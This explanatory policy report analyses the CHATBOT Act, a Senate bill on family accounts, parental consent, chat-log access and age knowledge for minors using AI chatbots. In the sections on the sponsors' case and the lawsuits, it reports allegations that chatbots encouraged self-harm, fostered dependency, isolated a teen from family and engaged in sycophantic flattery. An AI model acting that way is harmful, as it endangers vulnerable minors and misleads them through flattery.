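# The CHATBOT Act: family accounts, parental access to chat logs and time limits for minors using AI chatbots

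## What is the CHATBOT Act, and what problem is it meant to address?

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) is a bill in the United States Senate that would give parents control over how their children use AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that hold open-ended conversations. Its full name is the Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act. Two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and John Curtis of Utah, and two Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California, introduced it on April 28, 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved an amended version on August 5, 2026. The bill is not law, and as of early December there were no reports of a full Senate vote.

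The bill therefore has two versions. The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) is the version the four senators introduced in April. The committee version keeps the same basic design and adds, among other things, duties concerning suicide and obscene material, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

The bill relies on family accounts, which let a parent control the settings of a minor's chatbot use and read the minor's conversations. Under the April text, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. A teen aged 13 to 17 could have an ordinary account if a parent agreed, or the parent could choose a family account instead. These requirements would apply only to services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, and only when the company knows that the user is a minor. The April text does not require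 companies to check anyone's age.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors give their reasons for the bill in two short documents with little evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, a one-page summary, begins with reports alleging that some chatbots have encouraged self-harm, fostered emotional dependency and exposed minors to sexually explicit content. It also mentions research on developmental risks, such as weaker memory recall and trouble telling human relationships from non-human ones, but cites no study.

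Much of the case for the bill concerns how long minors spend talking to chatbots. According to the summary, the dangers become more severe in long interactions, partly because a chatbot can "drift", or stray from the behavior its maker intended. Some companies prolong these interactions with rewards, nudges and notifications. They may also use a minor's data for targeted advertising or encourage minors to spend money inside the service.

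The other complaint is that parents cannot see any of this. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release for the launch, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, Cruz said that chatbots had developed so rapidly that many parents were left "in the dark". Schatz said that chatbots were replacing some children's real relationships and cutting them off from family and friends. The supporters in the release are politically mixed. They include the American Federation of Teachers and the American Counseling Association, as well as the America First Policy Institute, Concerned Women for America's lobbying arm and Encode AI, an AI policy group.

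According to the same release, chatbots help children learn and do research, which partly explains why the sponsors chose parental control over a ban. A stricter rival bill, the GUARD Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require companies to verify ages and would bar minors from AI companions altogether (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*). Legal caution probably also influenced the CHATBOT Act's sponsors, since Commerce Committee staff said they wanted a law that courts would not strike down on free-speech grounds, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*.

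Of the harms that the sponsors describe, the April text addresses prolonged use much more directly than self-harm and sexual content. A parent with a family account could limit the time a child spends with the chatbot and switch off badges, push alerts and any output that the chatbot produces without a prompt. But no clause requires a company to stop its chatbot from producing self-harm or sexual content, so parents would have to rely largely on reading the conversations and would discover such content only after the chatbot had produced it. The committee version narrows that gap by requiring reasonable efforts at prevention.

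The sponsors ask for more research on how chatbots affect minors' development. The April text directs the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, to study how using chatbots for companionship affects minors. The study would also cover how common "sycophantic" behavior (excessive agreement and flattery) is and how it affects them. The deadlines are somewhat inconsistent, because the foundation would have two years from enactment to conduct the study but one year to report its findings.

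### How many minors use chatbots

Most American children aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot, according to the most recent figures, from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The survey of 1,204 children, conducted between March 18 and 26, 2026, found that 67% had used one, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The bill's strictest rule applies to the youngest group. The bill would probably reach a good deal fewer minors than these figures suggest, because the survey counted any child who had ever used a chatbot, and children can use ChatGPT without signing up, whereas the April text defines a "user" as someone who registers an account or creates a profile.

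An earlier survey gives a similar figure for teenagers and more detail on how often they use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that 64% of those aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. The center surveyed 1,458 teens and their parents from September 25 to October 9, 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that only about half of the parents said their teen used chatbots. This difference gives some support to the claim that parents are uninformed, but it concerns only whether they know that their teen uses chatbots, not whether they know what the conversations are about.

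Common Sense Media has more direct evidence on that point. Among the children who had used chatbots, 17% said that one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for someone their age. Only a third of this group had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, and 53% had not (the rest preferred not to say). The children decided for themselves what was inappropriate, so the 17% could include reports of anything from a swear word to the sexual material that worries the sponsors.

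Emotional use is harder to measure. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teens had used chatbots to get emotional support or advice. In the Common Sense Media survey, 37% of the children who used AI, or roughly 32% of the full sample, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The second question was broader because it covered all kinds of AI, not only chatbots, and because a child can discuss a problem without seeking support. Both figures are minorities but represent a large number of children.

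The survey also found signs of the dependency that the sponsors describe. One in five of the young AI users said that a month without AI would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media is rightly cautious about this result, since a single survey cannot show whether lonely children turn to AI for company or heavy use crowds out healthier ways of coping.

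### The lawsuits

Much of the political pressure behind the bill comes from bereaved parents who have sued chatbot companies. Megan Garcia filed the first of these suits, against Google and Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son Sewell had allegedly spent the months before his suicide in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots. Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026. The complaint in *Montoya v. Character Technologies* alleges that 13-year-old Juliana Peralta became intensely dependent on a chatbot called "Hero" and that it isolated her from her family. Juliana died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after creating her account.

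In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's design made those redirections easy to bypass.

At the ages Nhando gives, all three would belong to the bill's teen group. A company that knew their ages would have needed a parent's consent before opening an account, which addresses Garcia's complaint that she had no idea what was going on (she had believed her son was using something like a video game). But she would have had a right to read the conversations only if she had chosen a family account. The Raine allegation is instead that OpenAI's own system detected the warning signs as they appeared and nobody acted. The April text would not have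 required OpenAI to act on them. The committee version would require companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and, where a family account exists, notify the parent, according to Cruz's remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

### COPPA, the law that the bill builds on

Federal law already gives parents some control over their children's data online, but only until the child turns 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, applies to websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and to others whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from such a child. Before collecting it, the company must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent". To meet this standard, the company need only make a reasonable effort, given the available technology, to make sure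 that a parent received the notice and agreed, for instance through a signed form or a card payment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the law.

The CHATBOT Act adopts COPPA's consent standard and extends it to users aged 13 to 17. A company that makes the reasonable efforts COPPA calls for would automatically comply with the bill's consent rule for teens. The bill also adopts COPPA's definition of personal information, under the name "personal data". COPPA's duty applies when a company collects data, whereas under the bill's April text a teen's attempt to open a chatbot account is enough to trigger it.

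The April text has no consent clause of its own for children under 13. It requires the family account and leaves COPPA in force, so a company would have to comply with both. The bill is separate from COPPA 2.0, a proposed update that would extend the 1998 law's privacy protections to teenagers. COPPA 2.0 had passed the Senate by May, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### What the April text would require

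The requirements would take effect one year after enactment. They vary with the minor's age and, for teens, with whether a parent opens a family account. A teen without a family account would get the strictest version of the basic account settings, and neither the teen nor the parent could loosen them unless the parent later opened a family account. Those settings do not include the limit on chatbot memory (the earlier messages and personal data that a chatbot draws on for new answers), so under the April text the company would decide how to handle memory for these teens. The one-page summary does not mention this exception.

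| | Child (under 13) | Teen (13 to 17) with a family account | Teen without a family account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opening an account** | Only as a family account | Company notifies a parent and obtains verifiable parental consent; parent opts for a family account | Company notifies a parent and obtains verifiable parental consent |
| **Time limits, rewards, notifications, payments, unprompted outputs, notice that the chatbot is AI** | Start at the most protective setting; parent can change them | Same as for a child | Stay at the most protective setting |
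| **Chatbot memory** | Parent sets the limit; default is the most protective option | Same as for a child | No required limit |
| **Chat log** | Parent can read the full record | Same as for a child | No parental access required |
| **Alerts when the minor tries to get around the controls** | Available to the parent | Available to the parent | Not required |
| **Revoking consent** | No separate clause | Parent can revoke; company must disable the account | Parent can revoke; company must disable the account |
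| **Targeted advertising based on personal data** | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| **Accounts that predate the law** | Company closes them unless the child has a family account | Company closes them unless a parent has consented | Company closes them unless a parent has consented |

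## Which companies and products would be covered?

The bill's coverage depends on three definitions in section 2 of the April text published by the U.S. Senate: "artificial intelligence chatbot", "covered entity" and "user". ChatGPT and Character.AI clearly meet all three. The assistants that Meta, X and Snap built into their social networks probably do not, although a 14-year-old can have much the same conversation with Meta AI inside Instagram as in the separate Meta AI app.

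### The definition of a chatbot

An AI system counts as a chatbot if it works "in an open-ended natural-language or multimodal manner," accepts input from a user, holds interactive conversations, and produces outputs that fall outside a list of exclusions. "Multimodal" includes speech and images, so voice companions are covered as well as text ones. The definition doesn't depend on whether the system has a name or personality or behaves like a friend, so it covers general assistants on the same terms as companions like Replika.

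The bill excludes systems with "pre-determined or scripted" outputs, such as a bank's help window with a fixed answer for each button. It also excludes systems whose outputs are "limited to contextualized replies or to a narrow, specified purpose", such as customer service, business operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information", internal research or technical assistance. Educational products have their own exclusion. A system that meets any one of these exclusions is not covered.

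The word "limited" seems to refer to what a system actually produces, rather than what the company built it to do. Many customer-service bots now run on general-purpose models, and customers can sometimes get them to write a poem or discuss a breakup. On a literal reading, the outputs of such a bot are not limited to customer service. A court might well look at the bot's purpose instead. In most cases the question would not matter, because a site like an airline's is not mainly a chatbot and is not covered for that reason. It would matter more to a company that sells a standalone chatbot for "productivity" and lets it talk about anything.

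The phrase "contextualized replies" is a bigger problem because the bill doesn't define it. Every reply from a large language model depends on context, so a broad reading would exempt ChatGPT, which cannot be what the sponsors want. They presumably meant something like the short suggested answers that email programs offer.

The education exclusion is broad. It exempts a product that "primarily provides information, experience, training, or instruction" in order to build "any knowledge, skill, or craft". A math tutor that a company sells to schools would be exempt. Adding a study mode would not exempt ChatGPT, since the rest of its outputs have no such limit. A language app in which an invented character asks a ten-year-old about her day in Spanish is a harder case, because the conversation is itself the exercise. The maker of a "social skills coach" for shy teenagers could make the same argument,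 though its product would be close to the companions that worry the sponsors. The word "primarily" helps such a company because it allows some talk that teaches nothing. The FTC could reply that the outputs still have to be "limited" to an educational product, and it is hard to tell which reading would prevail.

### The definition of a covered entity

The bill's duties fall on a "covered entity", which is a public-facing website, online service or software application that provides a chatbot to users "as its primary function". A product that includes a chatbot but has a different primary function would not be covered.

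The term "public-facing" excludes a chatbot that an employer runs for its staff, and perhaps one that a school district offers only to its own pupils. "Primary function" excludes far more products, but the April text gives no test for identifying a product's primary function. The FTC or a court could consider how people spend their time in the app, what the company advertises, or where the revenue comes from. These would give the same answer for most products, but might not for an app that began as a chatbot and has since added a video feed, games and a shop.

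The bill defines the covered entity as the service, such as ChatGPT, rather than the company that runs it, such as OpenAI. Each product therefore has to meet the definition separately, so Meta could have every duty in the bill for its Meta AI app and none for Instagram. The drafting is a little awkward because only the operator can phone a parent or pay a penalty. The enforcement clause refers to "any person who violates this Act", so a court would presumably hold the operator responsible.

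Under the same approach, if a start-up builds a companion app on a model it rents from Google or OpenAI, the app is the covered entity. The supplier apparently has no duties for that app, because the model is not itself a public-facing chatbot.

### The definition of a user, and chatting without an account

A "user" must have an account or profile, so people who chat without logging in are not users. How much of the bill applies to them depends on their age, because only some of the operative clauses rely on that term.

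Section 3's rule for children under 13 applies to an "individual" who wants to "access" a chatbot. It should therefore require a family account for a nine-year-old who opens ChatGPT without an account and types her age. In practice, children that young would usually still get through, since a company seldom knows an anonymous visitor's age. The consent rule for teens applies only when a teen tries to create an account or profile, so a 15-year-old could avoid it by never logging in. The ban on targeted advertising protects only "users", so it would protect neither the nine-year-old nor the 15-year-old.

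A covered entity must provide its chatbot "to users", and the bill defines users as having accounts or profiles. A company whose chatbot offered no accounts might therefore not be covered, and then even the rule for young children would not apply. The large services are unlikely to give up accounts, which they need for subscriptions and saved conversations, but a small companion site could.

The definition also requires that the person register "in order to access" the chatbot. Many people sign in to the Gemini app with a Google account that they opened years earlier for email, so they did not literally register it in order to access Gemini. A company could raise this as a defense, but a court would probably find that the first sign-in to Gemini creates a profile.

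### The test applied to particular products

The table below shows how the April text would apply to products that minors use or might use. Where the answer is arguable, the last column gives the wording at issue.

| Product | Covered? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, Claude, the Gemini app** | Clearly in | Open-ended conversation is the "primary function" |
| **Character.AI, Replika** | Clearly in | Same |
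| **Standalone Meta AI and Grok apps** | In, as long as chat remains the main activity | "Primary function" |
| **Meta AI inside Instagram and WhatsApp, Grok inside X** | Arguable, probably out | "Primary function"; "in order to access" |
| **Snapchat's My AI** | Arguable, probably out | Same |
| **AI answers in a search engine** | Clearly out | "Primary function"; a single summary is also not an "interactive" conversation |
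| **Assistant inside a word processor or spreadsheet** | Clearly out | "Productivity and analysis related to source information"; "primary function" |
| **School tutor** | Out if it keeps to teaching | "Limited to an educational product or service" |
| **Customer-service bot on a company's website** | Clearly out | "Customer service"; "primary function" |
| **AI toy** | Arguable | "Website, online service, or software application"; "user" |
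| **Personal agent such as OpenAI's Dots** | Arguable | "Primary function" |
| **ChatGPT without logging in** | Rule for under-13s applies; consent rule for teens does not | "Individual" and "user" |

Some companies bar minors from using their chatbots, but a ban does not exclude a service from the definition. If such a company learned that a customer was 12, it would have to require a family account or refuse access.

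A talking toy is a physical object, so it is not a website, an online service or an application. But many such toys depend on an online service that interprets the child's speech and composes the answer. An enforcer could treat that service as the covered entity, since conversation may well be its primary function. A parent normally sets the toy up, which makes the parent the "user", although the rule for under-13s would still cover the child as an "individual". The senators may not have meant to settle these questions in this bill. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee also approved a separate bill on AI toys. As Cruz described it, that bill would order a study of injury risks and a joint action plan from two federal agencies. His description includes nothing like a family account.

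Agents are harder to classify, and they will probably matter more. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a person connects. A Dot probably meets the definition of a chatbot, because it takes instructions in ordinary language and can handle almost any errand. But OpenAI could argue that the primary function of the service is to complete tasks and that the conversation is only how people request them. The opposing argument is that people also ask ChatGPT to complete tasks, and nobody doubts that ChatGPT is covered. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, parents would lose the ability to switch off unprompted outputs for the kind of product that acts most on its own initiative.

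### Assistants inside social networks

Under the April text, Instagram, WhatsApp and X do not seem to be covered entities. Instagram is mainly for sharing photos and videos, WhatsApp for messaging, and X for reading and writing posts. But all three contain a general-purpose assistant that can discuss homework, sex or suicide for as long as the user likes. If they are not covered, the requirements for family accounts, parental consent, time limits and parental access to chat logs would not apply when a minor uses these assistants. Neither would the advertising ban, which also binds only covered entities.

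An enforcer could counter that Meta AI is a single online service, available through its own app, Instagram, WhatsApp and other products, and that its primary function is plainly chat. This reading is plausible because the bill doesn't define "online service". However, it would make the words "primary function" almost meaningless, since any feature could count as a service in its own right, and courts dislike readings that make part of a statute pointless. The definition of "user" is also an obstacle, because a teenager who joined Instagram to follow her friends did not register "in order to access" Meta AI.

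The "primary function" wording mostly adds an exemption for open-ended assistants inside larger products. It is unclear whether the sponsors intended this gap. They may have wanted to avoid regulating every website with a help window, but the exclusions for customer service and technical assistance already protect those websites.

The sponsors could also have used the broader definition in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), the stricter rival bill, which has cleared its own committee. That bill defines a covered entity as any person who makes a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". This wording applies to the company instead of the service, so Meta would have duties for its assistant in Instagram as well as for its separate app.

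Other Senate bills take the same approach. The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which the Commerce Committee approved on the same day as the CHATBOT Act, applies to any person that "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot. The *SAFE KIDS ACT* (2026) uses nearly the same words. Curtis and Schiff, two of the CHATBOT Act's sponsors, introduced that bill in June without the "primary function" test, whatever their view of the test had been in April.

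The gap is easy to overlook. In *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026), eWeek told technology buyers that the bill applies to public-facing chatbots that can hold open-ended conversations, citing the committee's description. A parent reading that would reasonably assume the bill covers Instagram's assistant.

It would also favor some companies over others. Anthropic and Character.AI offer their chatbots mainly as standalone services, so they would have to build family accounts and obtain consent. Meta and X could comply for their standalone apps and still offer minors the same assistant elsewhere without involving a parent. They might adopt safeguards for those minors voluntarily, but they could withdraw those safeguards at any time. Meta has already barred teens from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t)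 Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

### Lobbying over the definitions

The best-documented lobbying for an exemption of this kind took place in the states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho and found that all except Georgia's included an exemption for chatbots housed within another service. The exemption could free Meta and Google from rules on suicide prevention and on sexual content for minors. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and a company representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a March 18 hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role.

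The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), which sorts chatbot bills by how they define chatbots, places the three bills that Google supported in a group with "extensive exclusions", including embedded features, voice assistants, developer tools and business tools. Wording from the South Dakota Legislature starts with a "primary function" test, as the CHATBOT Act does, and then separately exempts any program that is not otherwise a conversational AI service but offers one "as a feature". The April text of the CHATBOT Act lacks this separate exemption, so the FTC has slightly more room to argue that an embedded assistant is a service of its own.

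It is unclear how much Google had to do with the wording. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told Transformer that technology lobbyists routinely supply full bill text and then use proxy groups to suggest local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had seen no model bill and described Google only as "consistent on what they want to see". The similarity of the six texts makes some coordination likely but does not show who wrote them. Transformer's article does not connect Google or any other company with the "primary function" test in the CHATBOT Act.

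The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents smaller technology companies, welcomed the bill's scope the day it was introduced. In *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026), ACT's president, Morgan Reed, praised a "narrowly targeted approach" that would not cover lower-risk uses of AI.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted the bill to be narrower still. Its members include Google, Meta and Amazon (Casper, 2026, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*). In a letter to the committee two days before the August vote, the association complained that the definition of a chatbot could cover enterprise software, customer-service bots and embedded assistants (CCIA, 2026). The April text explicitly excludes customer service, but the association was responding to a later draft. It also asked the committee to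 exempt developers of general-purpose AI when another company puts their system into a chatbot.

CCIA's main proposal was to cover only systems "designed and marketed" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. That version would still cover Character.AI and Replika, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would very likely drop out, and with them most of the services that the April text clearly covers.

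ITIF defends a distinction of this sort, arguing that most bills wrongly group AI companions with general-purpose chatbots, which do not simulate relationships, and so regulate retail and customer-service tools that pose a negligible risk of emotional dependency. It prefers bills with separate tiers for different kinds of chatbot. The argument is convincing for shopping assistants, and the April text already largely reflects it. It is much weaker for general-purpose chatbots, because people do not use them only as advertised. Adam Raine's family is suing over conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and many of the children in the Common Sense Media survey had discussed their feelings with some kind of AI.

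According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its capability to simulate social interaction, regardless of how the company markets it. A general-purpose chatbot that can act like a devoted friend could therefore be covered, whereas under CCIA's definition its maker could avoid coverage by advertising it as a research assistant.

CCIA appears to have lost the argument over embedded assistants, at least for now. It objects in its letter that "recent revisions removed the bill's 'primary function' limitation", so the law might now cover assistants that are one feature among many on a larger platform. CCIA discusses three bills in the letter and does not name the one it means here, but in the same paragraph it uses "covered entity", the CHATBOT Act's term. If the limitation was still gone when the committee voted, the committee version would cover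 Meta AI in Instagram, Grok in X and My AI in Snapchat, depending on what it requires of a "user". The letter is not enough to confirm that the limitation was still gone, because the senators approved their substitute text "as modified", along with two further amendments.

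## When does a company count as knowing that a user is a minor?

Even when the bill clearly covers a service, such as ChatGPT, the company would have almost no duties toward a minor until it "knows" the user's age. The U.S. Senate's April text applies this condition to the family-account rule for children, the consent rule for teens, the closing of older accounts and the ban on targeted advertising. If a 12-year-old entered a false birth date and nothing else revealed her age, she could use ChatGPT as an adult does without OpenAI breaking the law.

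### The two-part definition

The bill's definition of "know" covers both actual knowledge and whatever is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A company has actual knowledge when a user enters a birth date that makes her 12, or when a father tells customer support that his son is 15. Implied knowledge is meant to cover a company that had information making it obvious that a user was a minor but didn't realize it, or claims it didn't.

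Section 7 sets out how the FTC and state attorneys general must decide whether a company knew that a user was a minor. They must rely on "competent and reliable evidence", take into account "the totality of circumstances", and consider whether a "reasonable and prudent person" would have known that the user was a child or teen. No single fact is decisive, so a stated birth year of 1990 would support a company's claim that it didn't know, but a year of messages about middle-school homework would weaken that claim. The company must also have known about the particular user, so surveys showing that most children use chatbots would not prove that it knew a given account belonged to a minor.

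The phrase "fairly implied" comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which uses it to determine when a company that breaks an FTC rule owes civil penalties. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that a defendant is responsible if a reasonable person "would have known" of the rule and that the conduct violated it, as quoted in Go Syfert's *United States v. Nat'l Fin. Servs., Inc*, a case-law database entry. Such precedents are of limited help with the bill because they concern whether a business knew the law, which courts readily assume, rather than whether it knew a fact about one customer among millions.

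### How the standard differs from COPPA's

A general-audience service has duties under COPPA only once it has actual knowledge. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, a guide for businesses, a company has actual knowledge if it asks for and receives information that lets it determine a user's age. A birth date would count, and the answer to "What grade are you in?" might too. The company does not have to investigate users' ages.

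The FTC also says, in its answers to common questions about COPPA, that a parent's report is enough to give a company actual knowledge of a child's age. But if a child gives her age in an online forum and nobody at the company is aware of the post, the company may not have actual knowledge. A company can therefore avoid many of COPPA's duties by not asking users their age and not reading what they post. The CHATBOT Act would make that strategy riskier, because an enforcer could cite company records that plainly showed a user was a minor.

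COPPA is stricter in one respect, because it covers services aimed at children even if the operator doesn't know any particular user's age. The bill has no such rule, so if a company offered a storytelling chatbot for six-year-olds, the FTC would have to argue that a reasonable person would have known children were using it. That should not be difficult, and COPPA would apply to the service anyway.

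### What section 7 does not require

The bill does not require a company to install an age gate, verify ages, or collect any data about age that it is "not already collecting in the normal course of business". The FTC therefore could not argue that a prudent company would have asked for a birth date or a driver's license.

It is much less clear whether a company must examine the data it already has. The exemption covers collecting new data but does not mention analyzing old data, and chatbot companies typically store many conversations. The "reasonable and prudent person" could be someone who has read a user's chats, or someone running a company where nobody reads them. The first reading would come close to requiring companies to scan conversations for signs that a user is a minor. Under the second, a company would rarely have implied knowledge. Section 7 does not resolve this question, which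 is probably the largest uncertainty in the standard.

A company may still choose to collect age data to comply. Neither the company nor a contractor acting for it may then use the data for anything else, or keep it longer than needed to comply or to show that it complied. These limits are useful, but they apply only to data that a company collects "for the purpose of complying with this Act", so they would not cover selfies it collected for its own safety program. They could also prevent sensible uses. Read literally, they would stop a company from using the result of an age check done to comply with the bill to turn on a filter for sexual content, since the April text does not require such a filter.

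On February 25, 2026, the FTC announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine age, according to *FTC Issues COPPA Policy Statement on Age Verification* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. To qualify, companies must use reasonably accurate methods, give clear notice, keep the data reasonably secure and make sure that outside vendors protect it. Section 7 has none of these four requirements.

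### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Most of the large chatbots have a minimum age. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot bar children under 13, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from Claude, according to *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the committee from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group. A minimum age does little by itself if the company accepts whatever age users enter.

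OpenAI also estimates users' ages. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026), the company announced a system that bases its estimate on how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general conversation topics to the list. The system can override a stated birth date.

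OpenAI moves an account to a teen version of ChatGPT if it estimates that the user may be under 18. The teen version reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay, and shows no ads. Adults can leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate.

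OpenAI's two pages give no error rate. The best available figure, from a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarized, is that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, about 12 million minors would be using the adult version. The system may well have improved since. It also classifies some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode but doesn't say how many there were.

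Estimating age from a face may be more accurate. ITIF reports that Yoti, a large age-estimation service, has a "positive rate" of 99.3% for people aged 13 to 17, and notes that accuracy varies with image quality, age, gender and region of birth. ITIF doesn't explain what counts as a positive result, which matters because it is far easier to tell a 17-year-old from a 30-year-old than from a 19-year-old.

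### A user who types "I'm in 7th grade"

Under COPPA, much would depend on whether the company had asked about the user's age or grade. If a sign-up form asks for the user's grade, the answer may give the company actual knowledge. If a user mentions her grade while asking for help with fractions, her case is more like that of the child in the online forum, and the company could say that no employee saw the message.

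The bill would weaken that defense. The company has a record of the message, which its software used to write the reply. If the chatbot's memory also stores the user's grade and its later explanations are at a seventh-grade level, the company would find it hard to persuade a court that a reasonable person with the same record would not have known the user was a minor. A single remark is weaker evidence, since the user could be a parent asking on a child's behalf.

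Most American seventh-graders are 12 or 13, so the message shows that the user is a minor but not whether she is a "child" or a "teen". The family-account rule applies only if the company knows that she is a child, but the advertising ban would apply either way. A careful company would ask for her birth date, although section 7 does not require it to.

### An account that scores as probably under 18

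A prediction is not actual knowledge, because it gives only a probability. Whether it implies knowledge depends on how often the system is right about the accounts it flags, which the 12% figure does not measure. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, a system that misses 12% of minors flags 88 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 900 adults (45), about two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to minors. If it flags 15% of the adults (135), the share falls to about 39%, and a flag is poor evidence that any particular user is a minor.

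The FTC could argue that OpenAI evidently takes its age prediction seriously, because it changes what a flagged user can see and stops showing them ads. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it uses the safer version whenever it is unsure of someone's age, so putting a user in teen mode does not mean it has concluded the user is a teen. That reply would be much less convincing for accounts with very high scores if OpenAI's own tests showed that nearly all such accounts belonged to minors.

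Even if a score did count as knowledge, it would often come too late for the consent rule, which applies before a teen creates an account, when there is no history of use to analyze. By the time the system flags a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date, the account exists, and no clause in the April text clearly requires the company to ask a parent at that point. The clause on closing accounts covers only accounts that exist when the law takes effect. The FTC might argue that the clause fixing a teen's settings at their most protective level still applies, because it has no timing condition.

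The family-account rule for children under 13 applies whenever a child seeks access, so a company can learn the child's age later and still be bound by it. But OpenAI's system estimates only whether a user is under 18, which does not show that the user is under 13.

The scores would matter most on the day the law took effect, when companies would have to close minors' existing accounts that no parent had approved. Since that rule covers both age groups, an "under 18" prediction could be enough. OpenAI would probably ask flagged users to verify their ages before closing their accounts, because it could not tell which of the flagged accounts belonged to adults.

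Running a system to predict users' ages therefore creates evidence that a company knows a user is a minor, though that evidence seldom amounts to knowledge by itself. This discourages companies from trying to identify minors. If two services had equally young users, the one that tried to identify them would have more to explain to the FTC. A clause protecting companies that use predictions in good faith would help, but the April text has none.

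A parent's word would usually be stronger evidence than a score. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* covers the case where the company is about to remove teen protections from a linked account but the parent believes the user is still under 18. It advises the parent to talk to the teen and says that only the teen can verify their age. That procedure would not protect OpenAI if the parent wrote to say that the user was 15.

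### An adult who writes like a teenager

The bill imposes no duty on a company when a 30-year-old uses slang and asks about high-school algebra, because a company cannot "know" that an adult is a minor. Mistakenly putting her in teen mode doesn't violate the bill either, but she must then accept the restrictions or hand over a selfie or an ID. Since the bill penalizes only the error of treating a minor as an adult, a cautious company would rather misclassify adults than minors.

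Her case also shows why a company should not be treated as knowing that a user is a minor from writing style alone. An actual 16-year-old could send the same messages, and a reasonable person could not tell the two apart. The FTC would need more specific evidence, such as a mention of a sixteenth birthday.

### Would companies check everyone's age?

Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, a brief from a libertarian think tank, argues that the bill would push companies to verify users' ages. It calls the "fairly implied" standard vague and says that penalties of more than $50,000 per violation would make intensive verification the safest legal option. According to the brief, companies would ask for government IDs or biometric data, and adults would have to identify themselves to prove that they were not minors. It also calls age verification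 a "precondition for access" but doesn't mention that section 7 says the opposite.

EFF makes the argument more carefully, acknowledging that the bill does not require age verification but arguing that companies would adopt it anyway because they could be liable without actual knowledge. It says some would ask for ID, which collects more information than necessary, and others would estimate ages, which inevitably produces mistakes. But EFF overstates how easily the standard is met when it says that a company would need only "reason to believe" a user is a minor. The test in Section 7 is whether a reasonable person would have known, which is harder to prove.

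Section 7 is a good reply to the claim that the law itself would require age checks. To win a case, an enforcer would need reliable evidence about the individual user, and showing that the company had no age gate would not be enough. The section is a weaker reply to the prediction about incentives, because a company's lawyers can recommend checks that the law does not require. Section 7(c), which regulates voluntary collection, suggests that the drafters expected some companies to make such checks. The FTC's policy statement on COPPA also makes the checks easier.

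Checking everyone's age may not be the safest choice for a company, although Reason Foundation assumes it is. The company would take on new duties for each minor it identified, and might lose that minor as a customer. The bill also gives no immunity to a company that checks ages but misses someone, although a careful check would help it argue that it acted reasonably. A small companion site that stores few conversations might prefer not to ask users their age.

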